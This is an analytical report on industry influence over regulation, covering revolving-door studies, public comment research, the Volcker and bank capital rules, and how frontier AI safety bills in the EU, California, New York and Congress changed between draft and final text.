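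Research on health officials has measured how often they move between government and industry, but not the effects of those moves. Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter examined the careers of 766 political appointees to the US health department between 2004 and 2020 (USC Schaeffer Center, *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave*). About 15 percent came directly from industry, and 32 percent left directly for it. Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023) reported that at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 8 percent came from industry and 54 percent left for it. Republican presidents appointed a larger share of people from industry than Democratic presidents did (18 percent compared with 11 percent), but appointees of both parties were equally likely to leave for it.

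A large outflow is unsurprising, because political appointees usually lose their posts when the administration changes and need new jobs. Their new employers also included insurers, computer firms and real estate companies with medical buildings, so many of these employers may have had little to gain from the appointees' past decisions.

### Why the job matters

The results differ partly because the jobs reward different behavior. When an SEC lawyer wins a large judgment, law firms that defend companies can see the lawyer's skill and sell it to their clients. When a patent examiner rejects an application, the firm that filed it mainly sees a lost patent and the name of the examiner who rejected it. An examiner's unusually generous decision is also unlikely to be noticed among thousands of others, whereas a weak SEC settlement with a large company may be reported in the newspapers.

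The methods differ too, though that can explain at most part of the difference in results. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same person treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compared different people. In the second kind of comparison, a lawyer who was tough in nineteen cases and soft in one, against a client of a future employer, would look tough on average. But patent examiners who later joined law firms were also more generous than their colleagues toward firms that did not hire them, by about 4.5 percentage points, so they look lenient by either method.

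Officials are therefore most likely to be lenient where one person makes many decisions that outsiders rarely check, each of which matters to a possible employer. Being tough is more likely to help an official's career where the work is public and employers need people who know how the regulator fights its cases. The earlier finding that lobbying banks received fewer penalties doesn't clearly fit either case, since regulators might have been lenient with those banks for reasons unrelated to jobs.

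### Who has moved in AI

There are records of who has moved between AI companies and government, but no published study seems to have measured how these moves affect decisions about AI.

Several people from technology investment and AI companies took senior posts in the Trump administration in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Ethics waivers let him work on AI policy while keeping some investments. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later helped fund Leading the Future. Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House science office, had been an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

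Other people have moved from government to the companies. OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026), which describes Ball as the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI later hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. An academic quoted in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) said the hire could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. By October, OpenAI had hired at least three former Trump officials that year and Anthropic had appointed at least two, one to its board and one to lead its strategy on computing power, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026).

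AI companies hire people from government for different purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). They seem to be hiring for expertise, and safety rules would require them to protect their models from theft anyway. OpenAI also expanded its policy team in September, as efforts to regulate AI grew across the country (Curi, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). In policy work, expertise in the rules is hard to separate from knowing the people who write them.

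The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has focused on Democrats. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists former Biden officials who now work in the industry. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that hiring them helps AI companies get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The list is good evidence that companies value these people, but not of what the companies got in return. If the companies wanted only connections, former Biden officials should have been worth much less to them under Trump, since Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists earn more when their party is in power. The companies may have wanted expertise or been preparing for the Democrats' return to power, which began with their victory in the 2026 midterms.

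### The testing institutes

The people who test frontier models for governments resemble patent examiners and bank regulators more than lobbyists do. Britain does this testing through its AI Security Institute, and the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers.

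Many senior staff at the British and American AI safety institutes have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the American institute under President Biden, had run a research team at OpenAI. Others have moved from government to industry, including Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, who joined Anthropic in 2025.

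Such an institute would be difficult to staff without people from the companies, because few others have worked with the most capable models. Someone who has trained a model knows where its tests are likely to be weak, but may also share former colleagues' view of which risks matter, or own stock in a former employer. The SEC study found no difference in strictness between lawyers who came from private practice and other lawyers. That is mildly reassuring, though the lawyers from private practice had worked at firms that serve many companies, not at the companies themselves.

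### Fellows and advocates

Outside organizations also pay some of the people who advise Congress and federal agencies on AI. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and agencies. Horizon received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the funding gave one school of thought too much influence over AI policy and might help companies with ties to the funder, such as Anthropic. Horizon replied that it trains people for public service without promoting a particular policy, and that its funders do not direct the fellows.

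In December of that year, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Both programs resemble the help to allies that Hall and Deardorff describe, because a fellow gives an office more staff time for AI. Horizon's reply answers the charge that funders give fellows orders, but a program can influence policy without orders if most applicants already worry about the same risks. But an office without technical staff may depend on lobbyists for information, and a fellow can check what they say. Industry-funded trips for congressional staff raise some of the same concerns and don't add staff to the office.

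Researchers could measure the effect of fellowships fairly well by comparing offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one. If fellows mostly add expertise, offices with fellows should ask better questions and write clearer bills, whichever side of the debate they are on. If fellows mostly bring their sponsors' views, those offices should move toward the same few policies.

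Advocates of safety rules have faced similar suspicion when they take government jobs. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that some staff at the American institute's parent agency opposed Christiano's appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research, would compromise the institute's objectivity. A strong view about risk can bias an official as much as the prospect of an industry job can, but it would usually push toward stricter rules, and the official has less reason to hide it.

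### What to expect from AI regulators

People will probably move often between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them. Patent examiners with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000, and many left for jobs that paid $100,000 to $160,000. AI companies can offer leading researchers several times a government salary, and far fewer people have the skills for AI research than for examining patents. This prediction would be wrong if most of the technical staff at the testing institutes stayed for five years or more, or if those who left mostly went to universities and nonprofits.

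Laws that make former officials wait before lobbying are unlikely to make much difference. Kanter notes that the wait is usually one or two years and that the laws cover little of the lobbying on agency decisions. The wait may restrict AI officials more than others, because knowledge of the latest models goes out of date quickly, but that would also make the government jobs less attractive.

The prospect of a job in industry could make government testers stricter or more lenient. A tester who publishes a report exposing a serious flaw in a model shows developers how useful they would be as an employee, much as SEC lawyers do when they win large cases. The same tester might be more lenient in private, for example when deciding whether to investigate a borderline result further. Based on Lucca and colleagues' results, testers who expect to become consultants or company compliance staff may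 also favor procedures so complicated that only specialists like themselves can follow them. That would burden small developers without necessarily making anyone safer.

We should therefore expect government staff who later join AI companies to be at least as tough as their colleagues in published work, and any leniency to appear in decisions that outsiders do not see. The comparison with SEC lawyers would be misleading if their published reports were consistently softer than those of colleagues who stayed, and the comparison with patent examiners would be misleading if their private decisions were just as strict as their colleagues'.

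This will be harder to test than it was for patents. There are so few frontier AI companies that a tester might hope to work for any of them, so comparing how a tester treats different companies would reveal little. Comparing testers who leave with those who stay, or decisions made during a hiring boom with those made during a hiring freeze, would reveal more. Both comparisons would require the institutes to record who made each decision and why.

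## What companies write to regulators and what ends up in the rules

In the United States, Congress often sets only the broad aims of a law and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Federal agencies issued 3,410 new rules in 2015, about 30 for every law that Congress passed, according to a count cited in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019).

### From proposal to final rule

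An agency first publishes a draft rule with its reasons, evidence and legal authority. Anyone may then send written comments for a fixed period. The agency may revise the draft before it issues a final rule, which binds people much as a law does. It does not have to make the changes commenters want, but courts are more likely to strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious comments, so agencies explain at length why they accepted some arguments and rejected others. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews important rules from most agencies before they are proposed and again before they are final.

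Companies can lobby at any of these steps, including before the proposal, when most conversations are off the record. Comments are the easiest part to study because agencies publish them. Yackee studied 40 rules and almost 1,500 comments. Coders read each comment, noted whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation and what the main requests were, and then compared the draft rule with the final one. The rules tended to move in the direction commenters favored, and many of their specific requests appeared in the final text.

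*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of whose comments matter, analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. *Comments That Count* (2026) found a similar pattern in the SEC's corporate governance rules. The SEC was more likely to cite letters from public companies in its final rules and to make the changes those companies wanted, especially changes that favored managers.

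However, a citation is only weak evidence that a comment changed the rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no corresponding change in the rule. Agencies often cite comments they reject because doing so helps them defend the rule in court. Many of the changes they do make are minor. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when a commenter wanted a change in substance.

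### When a letter and a rule share the same words

Nobody can read millions of comments, so researchers increasingly use software to find wording shared by a comment and a final rule. An invented example shows what this method can and cannot reveal. An agency proposes that "developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours." A company asks for "within 15 days of confirming them" instead. A university researcher suggests two weeks, starting when the developer is sure what happened. The final rule requires reports "within 15 days of confirming them."

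The final rule has five words that the draft did not: "15," "days," "of," "confirming" and "them." All five are in the company's letter and none are in the researcher's, so a program that counts shared words would give the company all the credit, although both asked for nearly the same thing. Even the company's perfect score has several possible explanations:

- **Influence.** The agency changed the deadline because the company asked it to.
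- **Shared expertise.** The company and the agency both took the phrase from an older rule on reporting cyberattacks, which specialists in the field know well.
- **Anticipation.** Officials had already told the company that they planned to relax the deadline, so its letter asked for something it was going to get. Or the agency wanted 15 days all along and proposed 72 hours so that it could appear to compromise.

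In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) object to Yackee and Yackee's result on the grounds that agencies may deliberately start with drafts that are too hard on business. If they do, final rules will move toward business even when its comments have no effect.

Word counts are also a poor measure of how much a change matters. If the agency replaced "must" with "may", it would remove the duty but keep seven of the eight words. Fan and Yao (2026) had this problem in *Who Gets Heeded?*, which compares draft and final rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their software measured how similar the two versions of each requirement were, but human readers found that it could not reliably tell editorial changes from substantive ones.

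The largest collection of comments so far suggests that agencies borrow language from them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathers 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses language models to match comments to the provisions they discuss. Among comments matched to a provision that the agency later modified, the agency directly used the wording of 10.8 percent and put the substance of another 11.8 percent into its own words. For comments matched to provisions that were new in the final rule, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 80 percent of a sample of the direct matches. The adoption rates leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they are not the chance that any given comment will succeed.

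Comments look less important when researchers start from the proposed requirements instead, as Fan and Yao did with 12,243 requirements from 29 EPA rules. The agency revised 69 percent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. When requirements within the same rule were compared, though, the difference could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed. Where a requirement drew many comments, those from organizations were associated more with editorial changes than with substantive ones, although the researchers could only guess from titles which comments came from organizations.

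These results make it unlikely that comments drive most changes to rules. Companies could still be getting the few changes that matter most to them, since one definition can affect a company more than a hundred other edits.

### Nonprofits that agree with their donors

Similar wording can also reveal ties that a regulator does not know about. *Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 study by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Francesco Trebbi and two other economists, combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants from companies' charitable foundations. A nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from the company's foundation. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule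 was more similar to the company's comments.

Companies may give to groups that already agree with them. The timing of the grants weakens this explanation, but a company could also give to a group because it expects a rule that interests them both. Grants can mislead a regulator even if they change no one's opinion. A grant might just pay for the staff time to write a letter, like the help to allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. The regulator then sees a company and a charity making the same argument and may take this as independent confirmation. Disclosing the grant in the letter would solve much of the problem.

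### The Volcker rule

The most detailed evidence on what companies do after a law passes comes from finance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, called for 398 rulemakings. One of its best-known provisions, the Volcker rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left agencies to decide which trades and funds the rule covered.

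Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied the period before the agencies proposed a rule. About 8,000 people and organizations sent letters to the council of regulators studying the provision, but 91 percent of the letters were versions of one form letter from a group of advocacy organizations. The letters that private individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words, mostly expressed anger at the banks, and rarely proposed definitions. The longest letter, from a securities industry association, was 19,500 words.

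Five agencies also published logs of their meetings, and Krawiec used them to count who had access. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93 percent of contacts on the Volcker rule between July 2010 and October 2011. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings. Public interest groups, unions, researchers and everyone else made up the other 7 percent. Krawiec notes that these counts measure attempts to influence the rule and don't show whether the attempts worked.

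The final 2013 rule suggests that access did not get the banks everything they wanted. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, an opinion article sympathetic to reform, counted at least 111 meetings between regulators and Wall Street groups and only 18 with reform groups, but concluded that the reformers had made a real difference. The rule might have been even stricter without the Wall Street meetings. Regulators loosened it in 2019 and 2020, when far fewer people were paying attention.

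### What the letters were worth to banks

Comment letters can be expensive to write. Libgober and Carpenter cite a New York Times report that one law firm charged around $100,000 for a 17-page letter on how to define a hedge fund owned by a bank. They tested whether banks gained from commenting by looking at share prices in the minutes after the Federal Reserve announced a rule under Dodd-Frank.

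They ranked each bank's price change against its changes at the same time of day on up to 200 earlier trading days, so a change at the 50th percentile was ordinary. Short periods are useful because many other things affect a bank's shares over a whole day. For example, when the Federal Reserve proposed limits on banks' holdings of physical commodities at noon on September 23, 2016, Goldman Sachs lost over $1 billion in value within five minutes. Over a few days, that drop would have been indistinguishable from normal price movements.

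Banks that commented had returns at about the 55th to 62nd percentile relative to banks that did not. Libgober and Carpenter estimate that this advantage was worth between $3.2 billion and $7 billion in total. They also examined the Volcker rule and a rule on debit card fees closely, and concluded that the gains from those rules came from changes that comments had prompted.

The main reason for doubt is that the banks that commented also did better when the agency announced its proposal, before they could have commented on it, so their letters cannot have caused that gain. Earlier private lobbying could have caused it, but so could the selection problem, because banks with the most at stake are the most likely to comment and also gain the most when a rule turns out milder than investors feared. The study is stronger evidence that the details of rules are worth billions to banks than that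 the letters produced those gains.

### The bank capital rules

A more recent fight was over how much capital large banks must have. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed raising the requirements for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, as part of an international agreement called Basel III. The increase would have been about 19 percent for the largest banks. Banks ran television advertisements against the plan, prepared to sue and sent in long technical comments. Some housing and civil rights groups also objected, fearing it would make mortgages harder to get.

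In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, outlined a revised plan that would cut the increase for the largest banks to about 9 percent and exempt many smaller banks from most of it. The agencies never issued that version. After the 2024 election, new officials took over and started on another proposal.

The industry clearly got much of what it wanted between the proposal and Barr's revision. It is less clear how much of this was due to lobbying, because agency officials had also disagreed about the plan from the start and some objections came from outside the industry. The later restart owes at least as much to the election as to lobbying. Delay alone was valuable to the industry, as in the fights over drug prices. Comparing the wording of comments with a final rule would miss this benefit, because for years there was no final rule.

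### Earlier and later than the comments

Comment studies also miss lobbying that takes place before an agency proposes a rule. Yackee found suggestive evidence that private contacts at this stage help interest groups get unwanted rules dropped before the agency publishes a draft. These rules, like bills that legislators never draft, leave no text for researchers to study.

Companies can lobby again after the comment period closes, while the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the rule. Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee compared the drafts agencies sent to OIRA with the rules they published. Among rules that drew lobbying during this review between 2005 and 2011, the text changed by an average of 18 percent. According to *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group,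 rules that drew more lobbying changed more, and the process favored businesses that wanted weaker rules. Because of the selection problem, lobbying may not have caused all of this.

Anyone may also petition an agency to write or change a rule. Walters (2019) found little evidence that business had captured this process, even though a friendly agency could easily use it to do companies favors. Agencies mostly ignored petitions from all sides. When they did act on petitions, they tended to make small revisions that softened existing rules, which probably helped regulated companies most.

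### What companies tell AI regulators

Frontier AI has too few finished federal rules for a study like Yackee and Yackee's. The research so far covers what companies tell regulators and what experts believe about companies' influence.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers take up), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The channels mentioned most often may be the easiest to see rather than the most effective. The interviews took place before AI companies and investors started their super PACs.

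Wendy Wagner, a law professor, has argued that companies can gain control of a regulator by burying it in technical information. If that were happening with AI, company comments should contain more technical evidence than others. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They removed duplicates and submissions shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract every source cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

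| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A typical business comment cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests companies may leave legal arguments to the groups that represent them. About half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 included more civil society groups than businesses.

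Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture AI regulators through the information in their comments alone. They are right that companies do not flood regulators with citations, but counting citations cannot measure a developer's main advantage, which is its unpublished knowledge of its own models. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test would take three months, it may have no source to cite, and the agency may have no way to check. The study's business category also covers companies of all kinds, so the results may not describe frontier developers in particular. Few of the 40 proceedings have led to actual regulation, so the study could not test whether any of the evidence in the comments affected a rule.

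### The EU code of practice

The European Union has gone further, with an AI Act that sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models and a code of practice that explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version in July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Comparing the drafts shows which provisions changed.

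The list of risks that developers must assess became shorter. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a second list of risks that developers only had to consider. Four risks stayed on the main list: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Civil society groups wanted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to stay on the main list, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested too. Industry groups had wanted the code to demand nothing beyond the Act.

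Outside testing was also disputed. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the Act did not require outside assessment of models. AI safety researchers argued that developers should not be the only ones to check their own work. The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation but allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The effect of this requirement will depend on how regulators interpret "similar" and "qualified."

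Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final code still has detailed safety duties, and Meta refused to sign it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which most civil society groups did not. As with the Volcker meetings, this is evidence of better access, but not of what the access achieved. The drafters could have shortened the list of risks without any lobbying, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

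### Where to expect influence on AI rules

The AI industry will probably influence safety rules most after a law passes, in the definitions, thresholds and technical standards that few outsiders read. Companies already do much of their lobbying at this stage. A study by Hye Young You, cited by Libgober and Carpenter, found that about half of 76,641 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 concerned bills that Congress had already passed. Research on financial rules, reviewed by Yackee, found that fewer kinds of participants take part when rules are more technical. For AI, the technical details could include how much computing power brings a model under a rule, what makes an incident "serious," and whether a small update counts as a new model that needs new tests.

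A law may require only that developers follow good practice and leave industry standards bodies to define it. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, whose work Tran and colleagues discuss, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. Legislators can limit this by writing the most important thresholds into the law. In the study of 40 rules, agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given them clear instructions. Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly, though, and updating them would take another law.

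To test the prediction, researchers should list what companies, safety researchers and civil society groups ask for when an agency publishes a draft, and rate the importance of each request before the final rule appears. The prediction would look right if companies got important changes more often than the other groups, especially on points the press ignores. It would be wrong if companies did no better on obscure definitions than on widely reported duties, or if they won most of their concessions before the law passed. Agencies could help by disclosing the meetings they held before proposing a rule, as financial regulators did after Dodd-Frank.

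Matching words will become less reliable as more people use AI to write their comments, because unconnected people who use the same model may submit similar text. The models could also bias what the comments say. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to comment on proposed rules, most of the models wrote comments that agreed most often with those from government bodies and least often with those from labor unions.

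## Frontier AI bills from 2023 to 2026: what companies asked for and what passed

Legislators have made most of the decisions about frontier AI so far, and they publish their drafts and amendments, so we can compare a bill's first text with its last. The comparison shows what changed but not why. A provision that companies disliked may have been removed because they lobbied against it, or because it cost too much, risked a lawsuit, divided a party or conflicted with a governor's ambitions.

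By early December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had enacted safety rules for frontier models and Illinois had followed with a similar law, but Congress had enacted none.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that such models should not automatically count as high-risk. ChatGPT came out that November, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for all developers of general-purpose models. Late that year, when negotiations were almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct.

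In December 2023 negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding rules for the EU's AI Act. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The duties took effect in August 2025, with a code of practice to explain them. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

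Lobbying probably contributed to the French and German objections. The French developer Mistral opposed the rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. But both governments wanted a national AI champion and might have objected anyway. The compromise suited European developers, since few if any of their models had used that much computing power. It was also technically reasonable, because the most capable models are the most likely to create new dangers.

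In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to this in May 2026. The companies got much of what they asked for, though the technical standards they needed to comply were also late. The delay fits the earlier prediction that companies in the EU gain more by postponing rules than by trying to stop them, but it did not cover the main duties of frontier developers.

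### California's veto and California's law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down and to take precautions against "critical harms," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A new state agency would have overseen these developers, and lying to it could have counted as perjury. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

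Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the new agency and the perjury penalty and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care." Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, while the other companies stayed opposed.

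Lobbying is a good explanation for these amendments, because Anthropic had asked for several of them in writing a few weeks earlier and Wiener publicly credited the company. Cost may help explain the loss of the agency, because California had a large budget deficit that year and the appropriations committee, which looks for savings, made the changes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection cannot fully explain the veto, because exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

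SB 53 began in January 2025 mainly as a bill to protect whistleblowers. Wiener added safety duties in July, after experts Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Trade groups for the big technology companies opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers comply by following federal or European agreements instead.

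The July version would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The more likely explanation is that the industry objected and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill. Expert advice cannot explain the change, since Newsom's own panel had favored outside verification. However, few organizations could have done such audits in 2025.

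The difference between the bills' texts helps explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 has no general duty to prevent harm, so companies had much less reason to fight it. Commentators often cite his expected run for president, which is less informative because it could explain either decision. A candidate might veto a safety bill to please technology donors or sign one to show leadership on AI.

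### New York's RAISE Act, before and after signature

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology trade groups and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken New York's RAISE Act. She signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in New York, and lawmakers passed the amendments in early 2026. The amendments dropped the ban on unsafe releases, cut the fines by 90 percent and matched much of the text to California's SB 53. They also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and created an office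 in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Lobbying is again a plausible explanation for the weaker text, but Hochul had other reasons to want it. She was running for reelection. About a week before the signing, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a law that matched California's may have seemed less likely to be challenged. Matching California's law would also save developers the cost of following two sets of rules.

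Companies had long complained about a patchwork of state laws, so the order in which states acted mattered. Once California had a law, the easiest way for New York to avoid a patchwork was to copy it, including the absence of a general duty to prevent harm. A concession in one state can therefore spread to others without further lobbying. Because the state laws are not independent cases, a researcher who counts each weakened bill as a separate industry success will exaggerate the evidence.

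The table below compares the state bills with the FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal of 2026. All five texts set their main computing-power threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra threshold for the main duties | model cost over $100 million | revenue over $500 million | over $100 million spent on training | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
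| Duty to prevent harm | reasonable care | dropped | no release at unreasonable risk | dropped | none, but Commerce could halt a model in an emergency |
| Outside audits | yearly | dropped | none | none | yearly, plus ongoing checks of the biggest developers |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours | required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order |

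Incident reporting survived everywhere, but the duty to prevent harm disappeared from both state laws. We would expect this pattern if companies fight hardest against open-ended legal liability. We would also expect it from cautious legislators who faced no lobbying, because a reporting deadline is much easier to write and enforce than a standard of reasonable risk.

### From licensing to a ban on state laws

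In Congress, companies' requests have changed more than the law has. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses, the Press Herald reported. Richard Durbin, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Congress did not create the agency, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

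In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill closest to the 2023 proposal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a set level of computing power submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing program. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. The industry had good reason to oppose it, but so few bills of any kind become law that its failure is weak evidence about lobbying.

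By then many large companies wanted federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules allow only budget matters in such a bill, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. OpenAI and Google supported a ban. Anthropic opposed it, as did many governors and state attorneys general of both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew from the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

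That vote makes support for the ban look weaker than it was. Cruz also voted to remove the ban, because by then it was certain to lose. Two days earlier, a five-year ban seemed to have a chance of getting the 50 votes it needed. The companies lost despite having far more money than their opponents, but perhaps by only a few votes. Party politics explains the defeat better than the balance of lobbying does. Republican governors did not want to lose power over their own states, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

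### The president's order

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered putting it in the annual defense bill but left it out. On December 11, President Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws.

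An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has made this argument against every federal preemption move since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State*, 2026). The order could still make states more cautious, as it may have done in New York. Companies had asked for preemption, so lobbying may have contributed to the order, but the administration probably needed little persuading because it included officials from the technology industry and generally opposed regulation.

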